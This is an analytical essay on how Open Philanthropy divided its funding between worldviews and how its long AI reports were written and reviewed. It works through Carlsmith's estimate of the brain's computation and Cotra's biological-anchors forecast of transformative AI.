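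Without the figure, AI would probably have remained a focus area, but a less important one. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced a larger bet on AI than on any other cause that year, mainly in senior staff time. Although he did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, he thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years", and that researchers could already do useful technical work. This reasoning is close to the sequence thinking he had warned against relying on in final decisions, although he also weighed how neglected the problem was and what philanthropy does well.

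That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate. When he first met the argument about AI's goals in 2007, he wondered why so few relevant experts seemed worried. He guessed that they had good reasons, perhaps the distinction between tools and agents that he later used against the Singularity Institute. After getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the apparent lack of concern was only weak evidence against the argument.

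He had also changed his mind about simple arguments with surprising implications. He used to expect them to fail on investigation, but now thought they deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. This relaxed the "regression to normality" in his 2014 account of cluster thinking. Dividing the budget gave some protection in case the change was a mistake.

### The buckets of 2018

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The main buckets matched three worldviews. On the long-termist view, a grant's value is how much it improves the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. On the near-termist, human-centric view, its value is how much it benefits people over roughly the next 50 years. The near-termist, animal-inclusive view covers a similar period but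 includes animals, with most relevant birds, fish and mammals having at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

Karnofsky's first reason for avoiding a single measure was that the result can depend on the unit. A donor might think a chicken's year is equally likely to be worth a hundredth or a millionth of a human's. In human years, a chicken's year is then worth about 0.5% of a human's on average. In chicken years, a human's year is worth either 100 or 1,000,000, with an average of 500,050, which makes a chicken's year worth about 0.0002% of a human's. The two answers differ by a factor of 2,500, though the donor's beliefs are the same. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

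Karnofsky also thought that relying on a single measure would mean passing up extraordinary opportunities. In his example, GiveWell's charities improve one human year for every $500, while cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken years for every dollar. If a chicken year is valued at 0.5% of a human year, the campaigns achieve the equivalent of 5 human years per dollar. A treatment for a rare disease that improved 2 million human years for $1 million would be 1,000 times as good as the usual human charity, but at 2 human years per dollar it would still rank below the cage-free campaigns. He thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway. Berger, an Open Philanthropy executive whom *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes, defended diversification more bluntly: he trusted philosophy "a little bit less" and would not treat a lack of philosophical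 rigour as a devastating objection.

For setting the size of each bucket, Open Philanthropy listed three considerations besides practical ones:

- Credence is how plausible the staff find a worldview, for example the probability that they would endorse it after long reflection.
- Total value at stake is how much good the money would do if the worldview were right.
- Fairness agreements are deals that the worldviews would have made if they were people bargaining in ignorance of the facts.

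Credence and stakes can give very different answers, as a simple model shows. Suppose that two worldviews share a budget, that the first receives a fraction x, and that good grows with the square root of money, so four times the money does twice the good. Each worldview has a weight w equal to its credence multiplied by its stakes. The expected value is

w₁√x + w₂√(1 − x)

This is highest when moving a dollar either way gains nothing, which happens when w₁/√x = w₂/√(1 − x). Solving for x gives

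x = w₁² / (w₁² + w₂²)

With equal credences and stakes of 10 to 1, the first worldview gets 100/101 of the money, or about 99%. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good implies that returns fall faster than this calculation assumes, but applying his guess to the whole budget does not increase the second worldview's share much.

| Ratio of stakes, with equal credences | Smaller view's share, square-root returns | Smaller view's share, ten times the money doing twice the good | Smaller view's share by credence alone |
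|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 1% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 50% |

In Open Philanthropy's own illustration, two worldviews had credences of 80% and 20%, and the stakes were 1,000 times higher for the less credible one. Under square-root returns, the more credible worldview would receive about $16,000 out of $1 billion. Diminishing returns guarantee it some money, but to protect it from getting so little, a funder has to refuse to compare the stakes or at least limit how much they count. Karnofsky expected a compromise in which a worldview with higher stakes would get more money, but less than this calculation would give it. He did not say where the compromise should fall.

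### Bargains between worldviews

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed treating rival moral views as negotiators. One approach uses John Nash's rule, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. In the model above, if both sides get nothing when talks fail, the product is w₁√x × w₂√(1 − x). This is largest at x = 1/2 whatever the weights, because multiplying by a constant does not move the maximum. If credences serve as bargaining power, each worldview's share equals its credence. A property-rights approach also starts with each worldview owning money in proportion to its credence, and lets it spend, save or trade that money.

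Open Philanthropy mentioned two related rules, minimax relative concession and variance normalisation. The first chooses the allocation that minimises the largest concession any party makes, measured as a share of that party's possible gain. The second rescales each worldview's values to have the same spread before adding them. None of these rules gives a worldview more money merely because its claimed stakes are larger, so they are open to Wiblin's objection to sandboxing, that a real discovery about the stakes would change nothing.

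Fairness agreements could restore some of that sensitivity. In Karnofsky's example, long-termists get extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within a century is above some level, and near-termists get extra if it is below another. Staff would imagine the two sides striking this deal before anyone had studied the risks, and then apply it using what is now known. Karnofsky thought long-termism would benefit from such deals, partly because the prospect of transformative AI made the present an unusually good time to influence the future. But to enforce the deal, someone must decide what the two sides would have expected before the risks were studied, and he was "quite unsettled" about how to do that.

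His provisional figures were mostly judgements. He expected more than half of all the money to go to long-termist giving, although he still doubted the population ethics behind it. He planned at least $50 million a year each for science and policy. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations; he thought under 1% would be clearly too little and over 50% clearly too much. Staff would compare their preferred allocations, and Good Ventures' funders would decide. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the staff still wanted to sharpen their thinking on worldview diversification before increasing annual giving much further.

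### Inconsistent trade-offs and arbitrary boundaries

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) showed that fixed annual budgets can waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose that in one year an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of human health, while the last $1 million in the animal budget buys 2 units of animal welfare. The next year, the last $1 million for health buys 4 units, and an extra $1 million for animals would buy 6. Moving $1 million from animals to health in the first year, and back in the second, would add 6 units of health and 4 of animal welfare at no extra cost.

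Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan partly addresses this, because money in each bucket could be saved for better opportunities. In the example, Open Philanthropy could spend $1 million from the health bucket a year early and hold back $1 million from the animal bucket until the second year. This would produce the same gains without comparing people with animals. But Open Philanthropy would have to foresee the second year's opportunities, and it also wanted stable annual budgets so that its specialists could plan.

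Sempere acknowledged that more elaborate versions could allow trades, but regarded them as hacks. He objected that negotiated exchange rates would depend on bargaining skill and stubbornness, and preferred to estimate the relative value of different causes directly. He guessed that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, but conceded that such work was very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes. His remedy suits a funder who thinks the values are comparable but hard to measure, because research cannot establish an exchange rate between values that are not comparable. A formal bargaining rule like Nash's would remove the effect of stubbornness, but its result would still depend on what each side gets if talks fail.

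The allocation can also depend on how staff divide up the worldviews. Combining the disputes over animals and over the future gives four worldviews, two of them long-termist, so an equal split would give long-termist work half the money. Karnofsky treated those two as nearly one because they lead to much the same grants. If they are merged, an equal split among the three worldviews would give long-termist work only a third. Weighting by credence avoids this drop if the merged worldview keeps the credence of both parts, but the allocation then depends on probabilities that Karnofsky called a major and subjective judgement call.

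### The animal welfare challenge

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the EA Forum that most of Open Philanthropy's near-termist money should go to animal welfare. Simnegar relied on Rethink Priorities' research into animals' moral weights, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and concluded that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

Emily Oehlsen, who led grantmaking in global health and wellbeing at Open Philanthropy, replied that human and animal grants had to clear separate bars, and that staff had not tested whether the two were consistent. She put the gap within one order of magnitude, which she considered within the margin of error. Her staff used lower moral weights and a narrower range of possible welfare, and thought the next animal grant was only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar had used. She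 estimated that the factor of 1,000 implied that moving a hen to better conditions for 0.85 years was worth a year of human life. She declined to give precise figures because they were so uncertain.

Oehlsen's smaller gap weakens the claim about how large the advantage is, but if the two kinds of good are comparable, a best estimate that still favoured animals would be a reason to move some money to animal welfare. If they are not, the size of the gap should not matter. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to equalise returns across the two areas, but would probably adjust its allocation if it became confident that it should and that the differences were large. In a follow-up a year later, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar noted that most of the critics still favoured animal welfare for the next dollar. Shulman, for example, rejected the moral-weight research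 but liked animal grants because so few people funded them. That agreement supports some increase in animal welfare funding, though not necessarily a majority share.

### The restatement by Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a rewritten version of the 2016 post, gives a firmer answer to the question Oehlsen had left open. It is undated but uses the name the organisation adopted in November 2025. It lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. Scientific research, which in 2018 had received its own allocation mainly for practical reasons, now counts as a worldview.

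The main argument for diversification has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value and raised incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing values, as a complication. Coefficient Giving now calls incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, while describing it as a controversial position, and puts diminishing returns second. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, though it doesn't claim to have a "precise formula", and accepts that the result will not maximise good by any single standard.

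Coefficient Giving says it might choose differently if it came to believe one worldview overwhelmingly dominated. If there is no shared scale, a worldview could dominate only by becoming much more credible than the others, no matter how high the stakes would be if it were true.

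## How Open Philanthropy's long reports were written and reviewed

A funder that divides money by credence needs probabilities. In 2016, Open Philanthropy based its main probability estimate for AI on conversations that nobody had written down. The long reports were an attempt to write down that kind of reasoning so that outsiders could challenge it.

### Reasoning transparency

In December 2017 Muehlhauser, who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, published guidance on what he called reasoning transparency. He thought readers of any analysis want to know, "How should I update my view in response to this?" Scientists help by describing their methods and sharing data in their papers, but they often say little about how confident they are in each claim, and may cite a whole book without a page number. Muehlhauser advised writers to open with a summary whose points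 link to longer sections, to show which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

Words such as "plausible" are enough for side issues, but a central claim may need a number because readers interpret such words differently. One of Muehlhauser's examples was Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for transformative AI. Another came from David Roodman, an Open Philanthropy researcher, who used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a solar storm like that of 1859 at 0.70% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 11.6%. Muehlhauser himself guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and he told readers that this guess was based on vague memories of conversations.

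Muehlhauser recommended that writers tell readers what support they have for a claim, which can be anything from a careful study to a source they have forgotten. He suggested phrases that a journal would rarely print, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In his report on consciousness, he gave the probability that each of several species is conscious, next to a table of factors such as how its brain compares with others. He explained that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition and filled in the table afterwards. Without that explanation, readers might have thought he had calculated the probabilities from the table.

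A writer can meet this standard and still give readers nothing to check. Muehlhauser approvingly quoted Karnofsky's admission about his undocumented conversations, because a writer who cannot share their reasoning should at least say so.

When the EA Forum reprinted the guidance, a mathematician commented that the style worked badly for questions about whole worldviews, such as whether capitalism is the right framework for society. Another reader replied that it would still help to know whether the writer had done prize-winning research on the question or was speaking from personal experience. A third saw no point in stating confidence, because anyone who disagrees has to examine the evidence anyway. That is true for readers who have the time, but few people can check a report of several hundred pages. A stated probability also lets people compare the author's forecasts with what later happens.

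### The worldview investigations programme

In 2017 Open Philanthropy's *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking* asked readers for literature on neglected questions behind its choice of causes. Two years later the organisation set up a programme called worldview investigations to study such questions itself. According to Coefficient Giving's review of 2018, Beckstead led the work at first. Staff were to pick debatable views that were key to how the organisation divided money between causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and publish something that outsiders could criticise. One example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. The staff had not yet settled on written reports, and considered publishing recorded conversations instead.

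Open Philanthropy hoped to have one or two thorough write-ups by 2020. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that the work had been much harder than expected. Most of the questions drew on several fields but didn't fit the methods of any one. Analysts had to learn several literatures knowing they would never become experts in any, spend a long time getting comments from specialists, and keep deciding which sub-questions to investigate properly. Suitable people were also hard to find, and the team had made only one new hire for this work, Tom Davidson.

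The team started on several questions about AI, but as its estimates of the time needed grew, it narrowed its work to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. Open Philanthropy had already made AI a priority partly because it believed the answer was yes, so the team was checking a decision the organisation had already made. Karnofsky wrote that changing the staff's minds would count as a major benefit.

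### An example: the brain's computation

Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst with an academic background in philosophy, wrote one of the reports, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). It took up an argument suggested by Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The question mattered because Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when people could afford to train different kinds of AI.

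Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and published notes of the conversations with their approval. These notes include Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, Research Scientist, Google DeepMind* (2019) and *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, which covers exchanges that continued for months. Seven people, most of whom he had also interviewed, commented on early drafts or parts of them. Six more neuroscientists, whom he did not name, read a later draft. Karnofsky, Beckstead, Cotra and others also sent comments. The report came out in September 2020.

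Carlsmith's report uses four methods to estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, to each other across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches one. If each synapse receives one spike a second, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One spike every ten seconds would lower the bottom of the range to 10¹³. Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave this method the most weight.

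The functional method compares part of the brain with software that does a similar job, then scales up to the whole brain. Neural-network models of the retina implied 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this range as weak evidence for a higher figure, partly because the models might use far more computation than the retina's job requires. He also compared image classifiers with the visual cortex, but the cortex does much more than sort pictures into categories.

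The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. It combines that minimum with the brain's energy supply to get an upper bound on the computation required. The communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not vetted its estimates.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. These estimates don't specify how the remaining probability is spread between the two figures. In an appendix, he gave more specific probabilities for one type of brain model, with a median of about 10¹⁵.

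In 2020 a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost roughly $10,000, so ten of them would have reached the central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about $100,000. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close. It would also need enough memory, and somebody would have to create the software. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. For example, one image classifier used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train.

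The report follows Muehlhauser's guidance most closely in how it handles uncertainty. Carlsmith called learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method. He estimated the compute for it by counting spikes, but a model that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is already at or above the top of his range. A model might also have to update electrical synapses, which connect neurons directly, every millisecond. They would then account for most of the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical ones. He left them out and explained that he did so mainly because experts seemed to think they played a minor role.

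Experts disagreed partly because they placed the burden of proof differently. Some assumed that simple models of neurons were adequate until someone showed that more detail was needed. Others started from the brain's full biological complexity and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Evidence to settle this is scarce. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith argued that forecasters still have to guess, and that a high requirement isn't the best guess just because they can't rule it out.

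He also listed weaknesses in his research. He gave weight to experts' speculations and had not reviewed the literature comprehensively. He thought his way of finding interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates, a bias that readers can correct for only by guessing its size.

### Four kinds of structure

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed Carlsmith's brain study alongside Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, Davidson's report on when artificial general intelligence might arrive, and Roodman's model of economic growth. Carlsmith's second report, on the danger from power-seeking AI, followed in 2021. Apart from the brain study, which supplies an input to Cotra's forecast, the main reports have four different structures.

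| Report | Structure | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, AI timelines | Weighted mixture of models | Weights several guesses about the computation needed for training, then adds forecasts of hardware prices and spending |
| Davidson, general AI | Reference-class calculation | Starts from the success rates of comparable research goals, then adjusts for the years in which AI researchers have not succeeded |
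| Roodman, economic growth | Growth model | Fits an equation to the long history of world output and extends it |
| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | Chain of premises | Gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies |

Carlsmith's chain is the kind of sequence thinking Karnofsky described in 2014. Davidson and Roodman also each work mostly within one framework and follow it to a result, although both test other inputs.

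Cotra's mixture is a partial exception. Because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, a guess with a weight of 10% can change the probability of transformative AI by a given year by at most 10 percentage points, however extreme its implications. The weight therefore sets the kind of limit Karnofsky wanted, which it does not do when people average estimates of value. But the mixture combines every guess with the same forecasts of hardware prices and spending, so a mistake in those forecasts would shift the whole result.

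Cluster thinking mainly applies when a reader compares the reports and decides how much to trust each. If a growth model and a count of failed attempts at AI both suggest a substantial chance this century, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, but weaker than if the researchers had worked independently. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's brain study, and she, Davidson and Roodman all commented on it, so the authors may share assumptions that none of them noticed.

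### The peer-review objection

Open Philanthropy published these reports itself. Some critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, think effective altruists rely too heavily on work that has not gone through an academic journal. His *Epistemics Part 1* opens a series on how the movement forms its beliefs, and its subjects include forms of publication and attitudes towards authority.

Open Philanthropy chose the question, employed the author, selected the reviewers and decided whether to publish. A journal, by contrast, sends a manuscript to specialists whose names the author does not learn, and the editor can reject it or demand changes. The outside experts Open Philanthropy paid for reviews had less protection than a journal's reviewers. Someone who signs a public review and might want to work with the funder again has a reason to soften it.

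Critics also worry that a long report from a rich funder gains authority without specialists' endorsement. Cotra's draft, which Yudkowsky later attacked, is 169 pages long. The EA Forum reader who dismissed statements of confidence also warned that citations can make a bogus argument look rigorous, because authors expect nobody to check them. People who hope for grants have another reason to respect such reports, whatever their quality.

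Defenders of the reports can point to scrutiny that journals seldom offer. Cotra's draft came with a spreadsheet in which readers could change the assumptions, and Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of several reports, including the one on power-seeking AI. Journal referees' comments usually stay private, so readers rarely learn what the referees disputed. Karnofsky's point that the questions fit no single field also helps explain why no journal was an obvious place to submit the reports. But work that crosses several fields needs more checking by specialists.

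These replies answer the charge of secrecy better than the charge that nobody independent could stop a report. The brain study is open to both charges, because its six unnamed neuroscientists had no power to block publication and readers cannot see what they wrote. Paying reviewers would not be enough to fix this, since Open Philanthropy had already paid for reviews and kept the final decision for itself. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) recommends such payments, and its author later added a link to Thorstad's fuller case for engaging with peer review.

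Academic publication has come late and has covered little of this work. Carlsmith condensed the power-seeking report into a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume co-edited by Thorstad, a prominent critic of the movement's publishing habits. The other reports in the table do not appear to have journal versions. The chapter's inclusion shows that the editors thought the argument belonged in the scholarly debate. It is much weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because editors of a philosophy collection have little means of checking them.

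## The biological anchors report, 2020

Ajeya Cotra's draft on AI timelines is the easiest of these reports to take apart, because she released the calculation along with the text. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI model. The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide by a research group that tracks trends in AI. The calculation itself has only four inputs:

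1. the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020
2. how quickly better algorithms reduce that need
3. how much computation a dollar buys
4. how many dollars somebody would spend on one training run

Multiplying the third input by the fourth gives the most computation anyone could afford in a given year. Cotra compared this with the amount that training would need by then. She used a single curve for each of the last three inputs and a probability distribution for the first. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that this distribution spans over twenty orders of magnitude. The probability for each year is the share of the distribution that has become affordable.

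### From the brain to a training run

An anchor is a biological quantity used as a starting point for guessing how much computation training would take. Three of Cotra's six anchors start from the brain's computation, for which she used a central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in line with Carlsmith's study. She multiplied this by ten, partly because human-designed machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A transformative model would therefore use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to do what a person does in one second, such as reading three or four words.

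The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra noted that typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a transformative model to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, roughly the range of human speech and reaction times. These ranges imply 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

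Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second, H is the length of one example in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples, and K and α come from experiments on existing networks. Her median for α was 0.8, so ten times as many parameters would need about six times as many examples. With her central estimates, training takes roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second in H.

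### Horizon length

H is the horizon length, roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. One that answers customer service calls might not get feedback until the end of a call, a few minutes at most. Cotra expected even this horizon to be shorter in practice, since much of what the model must learn is how to write sensible English.

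Her example of a longer horizon was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A person needs hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices. If one-minute examples were enough, the same formula would put the cost at little more than $3 million. Cotra thought the higher price might explain why nobody had built such a model, since it would not have been worth the money.

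Her case for long horizons starts with how inefficiently models learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as fast as a person can. People got that ability through natural selection, which could favour better learners only after animals had lived and reproduced. If training has to produce the same ability by a similar process, each training example could last months or years.

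She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human supervisors can reward a step that looks likely to pay off later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Trainers can break a long chain of reasoning into short steps and teach those. Long-term behaviour may also be simple to learn once a model has the short-term skills. OpenAI's Dota system, with a horizon of about two minutes, beat people at a game that lasts around twenty because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

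Most tasks mix skills of different lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody in 2020 had evidence that could settle which was closer.

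### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000, and treated each range as a separate anchor. She added three more anchors based on other biological quantities. She weighted each anchor by her probability that it correctly describes the least computation needed.

| Anchor | What it takes as its guide | Median need in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
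|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain's computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
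| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | A need greater than the evolution anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

Some later accounts differ from the report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives the number of anchors as five and the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

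The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, giving 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, for example, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text.

She then applied what she called an efficient-markets argument. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, somebody would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a huge economic effect. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The argument is strongest for the lowest amounts, which companies could easily have afforded, and weaker near the top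 of the range, where a run would have cost far more than any company had tried to spend.

For the genome anchor, Cotra observed that evolution searched among compact genomes, not among all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and the brain-sized network has several hundred thousand times as many parameters. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Mice have a genome of about the same size, so by this reasoning a model that learned new games quickly should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train, but no such model existed. She gave the anchor a 10% weight, mainly because the genome might indicate how much of a network's training has to involve long examples.

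The evolution anchor multiplies roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Most of that rate comes from tiny animals. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed about 10,000 FLOP per second. She did not adjust the total, although researchers could probably do better than natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. One reason was that she might have undercounted, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons.

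Cotra defended giving only 10% to "none of these" by comparing AlphaStar with evolution. By her estimates, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution did in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She could understand someone choosing 25% instead, but not 50% or more. The comparison shows that engineers can beat evolution by a wide margin on some tasks, but not that they can do so in producing the ability to learn new skills, which she thought models had not yet clearly displayed.

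She regarded the long-horizon network as a conservative default, and thought it 80% likely that this anchor or one requiring less compute would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to cut the required horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but perhaps not by a million. She based the other weights on similar judgements, and said they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

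### When the medium-horizon run becomes affordable

For example, the medium-horizon anchor has a median horizon of about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds. Multiplying this by 10³⁰ FLOP gives the 3 × 10³⁴ in the table.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of between one and five orders of magnitude. For this anchor, a halving every two years means ten halvings by 2040, which divides the requirement by 1,024. That leaves about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the report's lower limit for this anchor.

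The rest has to come from cheaper computing and higher spending. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion that year, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. She based this ceiling on comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. If that economy's GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s.

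| Year | Computation needed (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Computation affordable (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 13 million times |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 100,000 times |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 800 times |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 6 times |
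| 2044 | 3 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $430 billion | 3 × 10³¹ | None |

On this simplified arithmetic, someone could afford the median training run under the medium-horizon anchor in about 2044. By then the anchor would contribute half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the total probability.

The limit on algorithmic progress matters more here than the speed of that progress. If the computation needed halved every 16 months instead of every two years, it would reach its minimum by about 2033, but nobody could afford that minimum until 2044. Without the limit, the date would be 2042 at the two-year rate and about 2039 at the 16-month rate.

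### The result

The full model combines all the anchors, and its curves flatten gradually as they approach their limits, which pushes the dates back. It gives a median of 2052 for when a transformative training run becomes affordable. Transformative AI itself could arrive later, because developers would also need suitable data and training environments, and a war, regulation or a slump in research could delay them. It could also arrive sooner if they found a cheaper route, perhaps through an AI system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high in the early years, when there had been little time to solve the other problems, and too low later.

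Cotra published three versions of the forecast, using what she called conservative, best-guess and aggressive assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an EA Forum post that compares forecasts, collects most of the figures below. Accounts of the conservative median differ, and some give 2080.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
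| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The year 2036 mattered to Open Philanthropy because Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by then. Cotra's best guess of 18% supports his figure, but her conservative estimate falls below 10%, though still above his lower bound of 1%. The report therefore confirmed his earlier judgement only for readers who roughly accepted its central assumptions.

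### Cotra's warnings and her revision

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra wrote that many numbers were still changing and that there might be errors. She said the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asked people not to circulate the graphs on social media.

One reader replied that the report was the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and compared it to a climate model, whereas other methods merely extended a line on a graph. The reader thought people were wrong to treat it as one model among several and average its date with others. Someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could still use the framework by raising the initial compute requirement and slowing the rate at which it fell. The reader's position directly challenges cluster thinking. But if the framework can accommodate almost any belief about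 AI, its authority as a forecast depends entirely on the numbers people put into it, and a second method is a useful check on those numbers.

Cotra had spent most of her time on the first input. She warned about the second: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." A passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten shows that her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained six leading systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months.

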